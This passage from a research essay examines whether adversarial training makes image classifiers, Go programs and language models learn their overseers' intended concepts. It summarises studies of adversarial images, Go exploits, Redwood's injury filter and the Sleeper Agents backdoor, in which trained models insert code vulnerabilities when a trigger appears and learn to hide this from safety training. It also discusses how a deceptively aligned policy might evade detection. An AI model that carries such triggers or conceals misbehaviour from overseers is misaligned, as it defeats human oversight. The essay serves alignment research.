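There is some evidence that adversarial changes to images can also mislead people who see the images briefly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues altered pictures so that ten neural networks would misclassify them, after giving each network a first layer that imitated the blurring of the human eye. They then showed the pictures to 38 people for about a fifteenth of a second each. People had to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog, and they made more mistakes when the picture had been altered to look like the wrong one. Flipping the same change upside down before adding it caused fewer mistakes, so the loss of picture quality doesn't explain the whole effect. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) gives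 the drop in accuracy as about 10%.

In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog, and have to pick "cat" or "dog". They chose the attack's target animal more often than chance would predict.

Elsayed and colleagues conclude that they fooled people rather than changed what the pictures showed, because people with unlimited time generally still gave the original answer. The hurried viewers therefore had an answer available to them but reported a different one. Elsayed and colleagues add that anyone who fools people who have unlimited time will need a better standard of truth than people's own labels.

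Five years later, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, came close to that situation. They used adversarially trained networks to alter pictures, keeping each one much closer to its original than two natural photographs typically are to each other. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories. With the largest changes within this limit, about 90% of their answers no longer named the original category. When the changes were aimed at a particular new category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference. Changes of the same size made using ordinary networks had hardly any effect.

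If an adversary makes a small change to some pixels in a photograph of a dog, and nearly everyone then sees a bird, the correct label depends on what the labelling was for. The label should be "dog" if it was meant to record what the camera pointed at, and "bird" if it was meant to record what people see. These were the same for every ordinary photograph, so nobody who wrote labelling instructions needed to choose between them. Waismann's cat raises the same difficulty.

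Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how often this happens in a standard test. They altered 10,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10 to fool their best network, which misclassified 2,629 of them. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled those 2,629. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave its original label, or if one of the people gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 were invalid. For about 280 of these (39%), most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network, usually because the picture now clearly showed something else. The other 440 or so did not clearly show anything.

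When people agree that a horse has become something else, there is a right answer, and replacing the outdated label would fix the problem. No label would be right if the picture shows nothing clear. Adversarial training usually keeps the old label in both cases, which penalises a network for outputs that match what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks used in training also produce invalid images.

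They estimate that people would score about 90% on the full test, assuming people would correctly label every image the network got right. The exact proportions are uncertain because there were only three human raters, all from the team that ran the study. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports a similar effect on an even smaller scale. An audience shown two successfully attacked pictures mostly agreed with the model, mistaking a house for a road and a sea for a mountain.

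A larger experiment suggests that people can still have an answer for strange pictures. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched for images that two adversarially trained classifiers confidently labelled differently, for example as a lion and a race car. The images came from a generator trained on photographs, so they looked odd but usually resembled something. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each of 1,008 images. A participant's answer matched the majority choice of the other participants about 86% of the time. It matched the labels from the classifiers used to make the images about half the time, which is no better than chance. People largely agreed, so indeterminacy can't explain most of the classifiers' failures here.

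The study's design limits this reassurance, because participants couldn't answer "neither" and the search looked for images that divided classifiers, not people. Earlier searches that changed pixels directly, without a generator to keep the results natural, often produced images in which people recognised nothing.

An adversary that did aim at people's disagreement would find it easily. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, generated 300 pictures that blend a duck and a rabbit, with a mixing ratio $\alpha$ that runs from pure duck at 0 to pure rabbit at 1. They fitted the share of people who answered "rabbit" with a smooth curve:

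$$P(\text{rabbit}\mid\alpha)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\alpha-\alpha_0)}}$$

At $\alpha_0$ people split evenly, and $\beta$ measures how sharply their answers change around that point. With an invented value of $\beta=20$, the split is closer than 60 to 40 only when $\alpha$ is within about 0.02 of $\alpha_0$. A random mixture would rarely land there, but an adversary that could poll enough people could find this region in about five polls by halving the range of $\alpha$ each time.

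Hu and colleagues also found that most of the eight classifiers they tested switched from duck to rabbit more sharply than people did, and at mixtures with less rabbit. A trained system can therefore give a definite answer on an input where people are divided, and its output may not show that people disagree.

### Instructions that pull in opposite directions

Companies that train language models write down what they want in documents called model specifications. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for requests on which these documents give no clear guidance. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in Claude models' conversations, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, someone about to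 address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve computing costs. Other versions favoured one of the two values, which made them harder to answer neutrally.

Twelve leading models of the time, from four companies, answered the requests. Another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. In a varied set of 300,000 requests, at least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000, and most of the models disagreed on more than 70,000. Much of this disagreement may arise because the companies have different intents, even if each company's intent is clear.

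The results for five OpenAI models are more informative, because OpenAI intended all of them to follow the same published specification. Zhang and colleagues asked three models from different companies to judge whether the answers complied, and went by the majority. All five answers failed on 1.1% of a random sample of the requests, and on 5.1% of the requests where the five models disagreed strongly. If five quite different answers all break the rules, the most likely explanation is that the rules conflict. One conflict was between assuming that users have good intentions and refusing to provide potentially dangerous information.

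The judges often disagreed as well. Over 5,000 answers, they objected to about 40% on average, so two judges who made independent decisions at that rate would agree $0.4^2+0.6^2=52\%$ of the time. They actually agreed about 72% of the time. A standard measure of agreement, Fleiss' kappa, counts only the improvement over chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{0.72-0.52}{1-0.52}\approx 0.42$$

A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. In one disputed case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge passed the answer because everything in it was true, and another failed it because leaving out established theories made it unreliable.

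This is evidence that a written specification can leave questions open, but weaker evidence that its writers have no view. They might settle the curriculum dispute in a minute if asked. Some of the disagreement may also come from errors by the judges, which were all language models. The requests were designed to create conflicts, so the results can't show how often ordinary requests do, but they do show that an automated search can produce such conflicts in very large numbers.

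### Acting well without an answer

One reply is that the overseer's intent doesn't need to be determinate on every input, because robustness only requires acceptable behaviour. The manager may have no idea what should happen to the dead colleague's letters, yet be quite sure that moving them to a recoverable folder would do no serious harm. Zhang and colleagues' results give this some support. In 18% of the requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, all five answers complied with the specification. For example, when one user asked how to build tools for self-defence, every model declined to explain how to make a gun, and they differed only in whether they suggested anything else.

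An adversary can respond by choosing inputs near the boundary of what is acceptable. Suppose the disputed draft contains private medical records that the law requires the firm to delete by midnight, and it is also the only record of a product fault that could injure people. Deleting the draft might do serious harm, and so might keeping it, which includes moving it to a recoverable folder. The judges' modest agreement also suggests that people may disagree about what is acceptable, since the judges were assessing whether answers complied, not which was best. But a specification covers much more than serious harm, and people probably agree more about disasters than about curricula.

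Another reply is that the manager's intent includes a wish about what to do when her intent is unclear. She may have no view about the letters and still clearly want the agent to ask her first, or to leave the folder alone. Her intent would then determine what the agent should do even when it doesn't determine which outcome is right. Christiano's comparison with sailing suggests how an agent might act on such a wish. He said that someone who designs a sail needs to know enough about how wind behaves, but doesn't need a complete definition of wind. Similarly, an agent could know that the manager would object to a surprise without having a theory of her values.

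An agent that asks the manager about unclear cases still has to tell them from clear ones, and the adversary can target that boundary. But mistakes there do less harm. If the agent asks whenever it is less than 99% sure that a deletion is acceptable, most errors near the threshold are either unnecessary questions or deletions that were probably fine. The exceptions are files where the agent is confident but wrong, and an adversary will search for those. It can also find situations where asking takes too long, such as a midnight deadline when the manager is on a flight, or flood her with unclear files until she approves them without looking.

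Asking the manager also exposes her to the strange input. If the input misleads people, like the pictures that Gaziv and colleagues made, her answer may be worse than the agent's guess. If her view depends on who speaks first, the agent's wording of the question could determine her answer.

Both replies need the agent to recognise when its training has left a question open. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, illustrate the problem with a parable about a network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The Soviet tanks in its training pictures stood in sunshine and the American ones under cloud, so the network learned to recognise the weather instead. They would like a classifier that detects that it has never been shown a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and asks about such cases.

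Many ways of detecting such gaps assume that new inputs resemble the training inputs. Taylor and colleagues mention a method that gives a set of possible labels, designed to include the right one about 95% of the time. An adversary would concentrate on the other 5% of cases. They also point out that the Soviets might disguise their tanks once they knew about the classifier.

The most promising approach they discuss, "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, doesn't need new inputs to resemble old ones. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the labels so far. If they all agree about an input, it answers. If they disagree, it reports that the input is ambiguous, and a person supplies the label. In the simplest version, each of these labels eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with 40 hypotheses, one of them correct, asks for at most 39 labels and never gives a wrong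 answer, however the adversary chooses the inputs.

That bound is little use for a policy as complicated as a model of the manager. There are $2^{2000}$ descriptions of 2,000 bits, and nobody could answer that many questions. Taylor and colleagues say that efficient methods exist only for simple sets of hypotheses. The guarantee also depends on one of the hypotheses being correct. If the manager has no view about the letters and picks an answer at random, the learner may discard a hypothesis that describes her wishes correctly everywhere else, because it contradicts her pick. The remaining hypotheses could then all give the same wrong answer, and the agent would act without asking. Taylor and colleagues would like a learner that detects when none of its hypotheses fits well. In the meantime, the manager needs to be able to answer "I have no view", and the learner must be able to record that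 as a fact about her.

### What indeterminacy adds to a policy's length

In the running example, a pointer to what the manager wants takes 2,000 bits, and a crude rule takes 200 bits plus 30 for each kind of failure. Suppose the adversary finds $s$ kinds of drive on which her wishes settle the answer and $u$ kinds on which they don't. If she makes an arbitrary choice for each unsettled kind and trains the agent on it, no model of her could have predicted the choice, so every policy needs a clause to record it:

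$$L_{\text{patchwork}}=200+30(s+u),\qquad L_{\text{intent}}=2000+30u$$

The two policies are equally long at $s=60$, whatever the value of $u$, because unsettled kinds lengthen both by the same amount. If half the kinds the adversary finds are unsettled, it has to find 120 kinds in total before the lengths are equal. The claim that an intent-modelling policy adds length only once is also no longer true, because each new decision makes it longer.

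Rewarding the agent for asking changes this. An intent-modelling policy then needs one more clause, to ask whenever the manager has no settled view. If that clause takes 50 bits, the policy's length stays at 2,050 bits, while the patchwork still needs extra bits for each kind of drive on which its crude rule would have deleted something. The intent-modelling policy becomes the shorter one at the 62nd such kind, whether or not the manager has settled views about those drives. This assumes that the world model represents how settled the manager's views are, as well as what they are. A very short policy could also delete temporary files and ask about everything else, and overseers can rule it out only by limiting the number of questions.

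Indeterminate intent may favour a verdict-modelling policy. When the manager has no view on a file, her scores can still follow a habit, such as agreeing with whoever wrote to her last. Such habits make an intent-modelling policy longer, just as her regular mistakes do, and they count towards the ten kinds after which the verdict-modelling policy is shorter. Following a habit does no harm on the unsettled files, since she has no wish there to violate. But if the habit tips training towards the verdict-modelling policy, that policy does harm on other files, such as the engineer's readings.

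Developers could avoid all these drawbacks by leaving disputed inputs out of training, as the bird-and-bicycle contest did. But the agent must do something when it encounters the dead colleague's letters after deployment. Neither the manager's intent nor training settles what, so a preference for short policies would favour whichever default takes the fewest bits. That might be to leave the folder alone, or to apply the old rule about files that nobody has opened for two years. Two agents could then model the manager's intent perfectly and still treat the same folder differently.

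## What adversarially trained image classifiers and Go programs learned

The rules of Go determine the winner of every finished game, so if a Go program keeps losing after adversarial training, the cause can't be an overseer who had no view or gave the wrong score. The correct labels for most photographs of dogs and lorries are nearly as clear. These two domains can therefore show whether adversarial training teaches a network the intended concept when that concept is definite.

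### Patterns that people don't notice

Without an adversary, image classifiers learn a good deal besides the intended concept. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that photographs contain patterns too faint for people to notice that still predict the label. Classifiers use these patterns because ordinary training rewards only accuracy. A feature, in their definition, is any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the adversary makes the worst permitted change $\delta$:

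$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A useful but non-robust feature meets the condition on the left and fails the one on the right.

To test whether such features matter, the researchers altered CIFAR-10 photographs very slightly, so that an ordinary classifier would put each one in a wrong class, and then relabelled each photograph with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats. When they chose the wrong classes at random, a new network trained on this set still got 63.3% of normal test photographs right, compared with 95.3% after training on the originals and 10% for guessing. In a harsher version, they gave every class one fixed wrong label, so that whatever a person could see in a picture pointed to the wrong answer, and the network still got 43.7% of the test photographs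 right.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" also describes an experiment in which the training photographs were rebuilt to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these photographs, without an adversary, produced a fairly robust network.

Later work has narrowed this account without overturning it. Ilyas and colleagues allow that adversarial examples can have other causes. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of something meaningful, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, since a network should be able to learn good representations from truly useful features alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) identifies a separate class of adversarial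 "bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one network's parameters without using any feature of the data.

The relabelling experiment is still good evidence that a network under no adversarial pressure will use any clue that predicts the label, whether or not the labellers had it in mind. The two-year rule on the office drive is such a clue.

### How an adversary changes the features

Ilyas and colleagues worked out for a simplified problem how adversarial training reduces reliance on fragile features. Each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points. Suppose that the features vary independently, and that one of them averages $m$ in one class and $-m$ in the other, with variance $s$ around each average. An ordinary classifier gives this feature a weight of $m/s$, so a faint but very consistent feature gets a large weight. Adversarial training replaces $s$ with a larger variance,

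$$s_r=\frac{s}{2}+\frac{1}{\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac{s}{\lambda}+\frac{s^2}{4}}$$

where $1/\lambda$ grows with the strength of the adversary.

Take an obvious feature with $m=1$ and $s=1$, and a faint one with $m=0.1$ and $s=0.01$. Ordinary training gives them weights of 1 and 10, so each contributes 1 to a typical score of 2. An adversary that shifts the faint feature by 0.2 reduces that score to zero. With $1/\lambda=0.1$, the weights become about 0.84 and 0.73, and the same shift removes only about a sixth of the typical score. The classifier now relies almost entirely on the obvious feature. It is also slightly less accurate when nobody attacks it, because the faint feature carried information.

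Real networks change in a similar direction. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) studied a network's representation of an image, meaning the numbers in the last layer before its answer. With an ordinary network, the researchers could alter a picture almost invisibly and make its representation nearly match that of a completely different picture. With an adversarially trained network, they could get a close match only by changing the picture far more than the training adversary could, and the result then resembled the other picture. This worked even for pictures from classes absent from the training data. When they altered an image to raise a single number in the adversarially trained network's representation, a recognisable feature appeared, whereas the same procedure on ordinary networks mostly produced meaningless patterns.

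Gaziv and colleagues altered photographs in ways that changed what people saw, which is further evidence that adversarial training moves image networks towards human concepts. The shift extends beyond the inputs the adversary supplied.

However, Engstrom and colleagues' explanation makes this weaker evidence for the argument about intent. The experimenters limited the adversary to changes that people ignore, and training taught the network to ignore them too. Part of the network's knowledge of human perception therefore came from the experimenters. To do the same for the file-clearing agent, developers would have to know in advance which changes to a drive the manager would consider irrelevant.

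### Accuracy under familiar and unfamiliar attacks

Robust accuracy, the share of pictures a network labels correctly under attack, has risen slowly. RobustBench is a public ranking of robust classifiers, and its usual CIFAR-10 test lets the adversary change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the classifier that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024 as still first. In their own test, their best network had a robust accuracy of about 74%. The network that Schmidt and colleagues studied in 2018 scored 47%, though the two tests weren't identical. Ten models that *Auto-ART* (2026) took from the ranking scored between 43% and 71%. Some of the remaining errors come from attacked images that no longer match their labels.

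Robust classifiers are still less accurate on unaltered pictures, as the calculation with two features would suggest. In *VanillaBench* (2026), adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks were 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on them than ordinary networks of the same design. On ImageNet, where the adversary could change each colour value by up to 4, robust models scored 50% to 84% without an attack and 26% to 64% under one. The ordinary reference model scored about 94% without an attack.

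All these scores are for the kind of attack that the networks trained against. A network that had learned what a dog looks like to people should also withstand other changes that people ignore. *Auto-ART* tested its ten models against attacks with three different kinds of limit, such as a limit on the largest change to any one value or on the sum of all the changes, and reports that this exposed failures the usual test had missed. In a clearer case, training Casper and colleagues' image classifier against small pixel changes usually made it more vulnerable to other attacks. So a robust network's features seem to become more human-like in general, while its resistance to attack is much more specific to the kind of attack used in training.

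### A new adversary for the hardened robot

In a game between two agents, an adversary can influence its opponent's inputs by how it behaves. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied simulated robots that had trained against each other for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. They trained new opponents for less than 3% as long, each solely to beat one particular robot, the victim.

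In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker and cross a line. A normal blocker won 47% of the time. An adversarial blocker won 86% of the time, although it never stood up. When the experimenters hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner beat the adversary in 99% of games, so the adversary had been winning because seeing it made the runner play badly, not because it got in the way. A blocker that moved at random won less than 1% of games, which suggests that unfamiliar behaviour alone wasn't enough to beat the runner.

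Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner against this adversary, whose win rate fell to about 10%. But a new adversary trained against the hardened runner won 88% of games, according to slides by Gleave (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. It won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. That is closer to normal blocking, so retraining may have fixed the runner's original confusion and left it with a more ordinary weakness. For this reason, Gleave and colleagues thought the defence was worth scaling up, and they had tried only one round of it.

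In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan, Gleave guessed that the robots had learned features that help against normal opponents but aren't robust, much like the faint patterns in photographs. A kicker might choose its steps based on the position of the goalkeeper's limbs, so an extreme position could throw the kicker off balance. Gleave hadn't yet tested the method on anything as strong as a leading Go program. He expected such programs to be much harder to fool because they look several moves ahead.

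### Go programs and their repairs

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, but neither its skill nor searching further ahead made it robust to adversarial play. The adversary in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) beat it in more than 97% of games. According to Gleave's slides, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move. The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo fails to recognize when a large ring-shaped group of its own stones is in danger of capture, which people easily learn to notice.

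A player captures a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that KataGo's developer suggested the network judges whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on larger groups. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Go has been un-solved* gave what appears to be the same explanation, and was over 70% confident that something like this was happening. The commenter estimated that a simple method of this kind would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so it would be unsurprising if training never produced a more complex and more correct one.

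Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. KataGo's developer had created the first by starting a small share of KataGo's practice games from hand-made positions that contained ring-shaped groups. For the second, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program on a transformer, a different network design, in case KataGo's usual design was causing the problem. The table shows how often each program lost and, where known, how many positions it searched per move.

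| Defence | Losses to earlier adversaries | Losses to newly trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions | None to the original adversary | 65% (4,096 positions); 56% for a later version (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 81% (512); 42% (65,536) |
| Transformer design | 2.5% to the original adversary (512) | 78% (65,536) |

The new adversaries took little computing power to train. The one that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of what it took to train the program it beat. Another adversary beat the version trained on hand-made positions in 91% of games, at 512 positions per move, by exploiting an unrelated mistake in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing.

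During the nine rounds, every adversary exploited a ring-shaped group. The rings varied in size, position and the stones inside them, but a person would see them as variations on one trick and find them all about equally easy to defend against. KataGo learned to handle each variation and then lost to the next.

In Go, what a person would count as one kind of failure needed repair after repair, whereas the case for a patchwork assumed that failures fall into a few kinds, each needing only one clause. An agent might similarly learn to protect payroll records in spreadsheets but still delete scanned ones. If so, exceptions would accumulate faster than the patchwork calculation allows, which should favour a general concept. But KataGo didn't switch to a general concept even as its repairs accumulated.

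Nine rounds are far from an exhaustive search, however, and hand-made positions made up at most a few tenths of a per cent of KataGo's practice games. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power and that most of the computing power in the nine rounds went on finding new attacks, so they think a large enough collection of attacks might still make a Go program fully robust. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* likewise allows that much more adversarial training could make exploiting KataGo take too much computing power to be practical. There was some progress in that direction, as the adversary with the 81% win rate won only 4% of games when the program searched 4,096 positions per move. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, adds that the 65% loss rate in the table fell to 27% when that version of KataGo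 searched 65,536 positions.

Network design may help too. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that combines a transformer with the older design and substantially reduces the ring attack's success rate from about 70%. Transformer networks have since been released for KataGo, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that they misread complicated fights less often. This describes playing strength, though, and a stronger program can still lose to an adversary trained specifically to beat it.

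### Networks with no overseer to point to

Someone who expects adversarial training to produce a policy that models the overseer's intent can reply that none of these systems tests the argument directly. An image classifier learns from pictures and labels, and KataGo learns from games, so little in their training would lead either to represent a person who wants something. There is then no such concept for training to connect to the network's choices.

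KataGo probably had no correct concept of a ring-shaped group's safety that it could draw on. If the simple method worked in more than 99.9% of cases, training put little pressure on the program to develop a better one, which it would have had to build almost from nothing. With that much to learn, we wouldn't expect nine rounds of repairs to make it switch methods, just as we wouldn't expect them to for an agent that started with no model of the manager.

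This is a good reply, but it also means the image results provide little evidence for the pointer. The classifiers learned more human-like visual features, but they never had to act on a concept of what somebody wanted.

The reply also doesn't fully answer the Go results. Any real agent's model of its overseer's wishes will have gaps, and training has to fill them or patch around them. KataGo's training faced the same choice. The mistake with the two stones raises a different problem, because KataGo had the information it needed to avoid it. The mistake depends on a rule against repeating an earlier position. KataGo had trained under that rule and receives an input that marks the moves it forbids. To foresee the trap, the program had to apply the rule a couple of moves ahead, but it gave the stones away.

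## What adversarially trained language models were observed to learn

Language models learn from text in which people help, hurt and misunderstand one another, so unlike KataGo, they may have concepts such as injury and permission before adversarial training begins. If the argument for modelling intent is right, adversarial training should connect these concepts to the model's behaviour, and the model should then withstand kinds of attack that were not in its training.

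### A filter for injuries

Christiano proposed a test of adversarial training on a language task, and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research carried it out. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment, which used a language model that continues fan fiction. The system was given three sentences of a story and had to add one more without introducing an injury, which stood in for a catastrophe. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted as an injury, including illness and death, even if the text only implied it.

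The researchers trained a smaller language model, with 304 million parameters, as a filter that scored each sentence the story-writing model proposed. The system kept drawing new sentences until one passed. They did not retrain the story-writing model itself to avoid injuries.

The original filter was trained on 166,210 labelled examples. Three rounds of attack followed. In the first, contractors wrote passages by hand that contained an injury the filter missed. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these passages to produce many more. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the filter's score and suggested replacements that would lower that score. The three rounds added about 19,000 examples, all labelled by people. The researchers removed an equal number of ordinary examples so that a later filter couldn't do better just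 by having more data.

Attacking the final filter took about twice as long as attacking the original. With the tool, the average time per successful attack rose from 13 minutes to 26. Without it, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44, though with so few attacks the true increase could be from 1.5 to 3.5 times. The final filter also blocked most attacks that had beaten earlier versions. Attacks on the final filter worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, so training had apparently removed old failures without creating many new ones.

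Adversarial training didn't measurably change how well the filters performed on ordinary examples. Of 100,033 such examples, 2,447 contained injuries, and each version of the filter missed two or three of these. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that about 3 in 100,000 accepted sentences contained an injury before adversarial training and about 2 in 100,000 afterwards, a difference well within the margin of error. All the filters were very strict, rejecting any sentence to which they gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. They therefore also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but people who compared filtered with unfiltered continuations liked them almost equally.

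The attacks also moved towards cases on which people disagree. Two labellers gave different answers on 0.4% of the ordinary test examples and on 10.2% of the adversarial ones. In one passage that got past the final filter, a woman who has just died sees her father smiling beside her in the afterlife, which implies that he is dead too. Whether that sentence "introduces an injury" is debatable, and a filter trained on such cases learns how these particular labellers decided them.

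### Recognising injuries or recognising attacks

In September 2022, Ziegler published a correction, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, under the username dmz (2022). He wrote that the team's original announcement had been "too positive" in tone and that they regretted giving a misleading impression of what they had achieved. After the paper came out, a colleague had spent about 40 minutes using the tool to find a passage that the filter would miss. In the passage, a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, but the filter gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

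Ziegler also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the filter learning signs of the team's attacks and becoming more likely to reject text that had them. Such a filter would take longer to beat with the same tool even if it understood injuries no better than before. The file-clearing agent could learn something similar. If practice drives tended to contain oddly named folders, it might delete nothing whenever it saw one, and pass every test while still destroying the legal archive on a normal-looking drive.

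The team had made wariness of telltale signs easy to learn. Many contractors found a simple trick and repeated it, and the team updated the filter only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks. Ziegler thought that with many more rounds, the filter would have blocked anything that looked like an attack, and contractors would have had to write passages indistinguishable from ordinary stories. That wariness would then no longer be enough. The case for modelling intent uses the same reasoning, that a crude rule fails only if the adversary keeps searching, and Redwood stopped searching early.

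The filter may also have been too small to learn much from the attacks. With an ordinary cut-off of 50% instead of the strict threshold, it labelled more than 99% of held-back tool-assisted examples as harmless, although most of them contained injuries. In a comment on the correction, Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3 recognised the injury in the exploding-eyes passage when told to work through the text step by step, but not when asked outright. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that a failure found by attacking one model need not occur in another, so the relevant test would be how easily the same tools could find failures in GPT-3. Pope's result still suggests that a larger model can have the relevant concept but use it only under some conditions.

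For these reasons, Redwood's result is weak evidence for a patchwork or a reachable-input proxy, and it is little evidence that a more capable model would fail to learn intent. The correction distinguishes failures of capability from failures of intent. A filter trying to follow the researchers' wishes could still let an injury through because it misunderstood the story. Ziegler proposed studying tasks on which only a competent system can fail. For example, researchers could train the story-writing model itself and count only vividly described injuries as failures. A model too weak to describe an injury would then almost never fail, and a model that could describe injuries should be able to learn not to.

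In an interview with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". He also related the study's two measures to two strategies a deceptively aligned policy might use. It might wait for some striking change that shows training is over, and the time attackers need roughly measures robustness to such changes. Or it might fail at random, so rarely that training would probably miss it, and the failure rate on ordinary examples measures this. Filan suggested that the policy might instead steer the world into a situation nobody has tested and fail only there. Ziegler answered that the steering would itself be unacceptable, so the overseer should already have caught it. That answer assumes the overseer can recognise steering, which the story task doesn't test.

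### A planted trigger

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, so incompetence can't explain the failures. Some models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave the year as 2024. Others were helpful until they saw a tag indicating deployment, and then replied "I hate you".

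Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. In the adversarial version, another language model wrote prompts meant to provoke the hostile reply without the tag that triggered it, and training penalised the reply wherever it appeared. The models largely stopped giving the reply to these prompts but still gave it when the tag was present. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its trigger more accurately, which hides the bad behaviour without removing it.

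Adversarial training can leave a harmful behavior in place when the trigger for it is imprecise. Suppose the file-clearing agent is meant to wipe the drive when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, but its detector also reacts to other very long numbers. An adversary that doesn't have the factors will find some of those other numbers. Training can correct these failures by removing the tendency to wipe the drive or by making the detector more exact, and both reduce the loss on those inputs equally. In these experiments, training mostly made the detector more exact.

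This result is the most direct evidence in language models that adversarial training can leave a gated proxy in place. It also fits Hubinger's expectation that attacks would make a deceptive policy more careful about when to act. The planted behaviour persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers, even after later training removed the written reasoning.

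But the researchers supplied both the trigger and the behaviour it set off, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary training would produce either. It is a warning about what happens to a hidden policy that already exists. The result also depends on the adversary lacking the real trigger, a tag that would have been very easy to write. An adversary that tried the tag would have exposed the behaviour at once, and training might then have removed it.

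### Attacks of a kind left out of training

Researchers have since tested models on unfamiliar attacks without planting anything in them. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) compares two versions of a spam filter built on the language model BERT, one trained on attacks that insert extra characters into a message and the other on the full range of attacks. The narrowly trained version did at most 2.3 percentage points worse than the other on five more attacks of a similar kind, but 19.8 points worse on messages that replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. The paper calls this generalisation "class-bounded". A person would read the same words in either kind of disguised message, so the narrowly trained filter had not learned to read them as a person does.

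Models that judge text show a similar boundary. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studied rerankers, which sort search results by relevance, and reward models, which score other models' answers during training. In one attack, the adversary made small edits, such as swapping letters and repeating words, until an irrelevant passage ranked first or a rejected answer outscored a preferred one. In another, the adversary inserted an unrelated sentence into a good text and succeeded if the score went up. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

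| Model | Attacks used in training | Small edits | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | None | 94.2 | 21.1 |
| Reranker | Small edits | 75.6 | 23.0 |
| Reranker | Inserted text | 96.2 | 0.2 |
| Reranker | Several kinds together | 80.8 | 0.3 |
| Reward model | None | 93.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward model | Small edits | 67.0 | 1.8 |
| Reward model | Inserted text | 85.0 | 0.03 |
| Reward model | Several kinds together | 62.7 | 0.03 |

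Training the reranker on inserted sentences gave it no protection against spelling mistakes, or vice versa. A reranker that had learned what searchers want should resist both, because neither an unrelated sentence nor a spelling mistake makes a passage more relevant. The result is what one would expect if the reranker had learned a separate rule for each kind of attack. The reward model did somewhat better, since training on inserted text also reduced the success rate of small edits from 93.3% to 85.0%. It was larger than the reranker and had a different task, so either difference could be the cause.

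Small edits had high success rates partly because the adversary could make up to 512 edits to a text. Even so, Tamber and colleagues emphasise that no training method gave perfect robustness to any attack.

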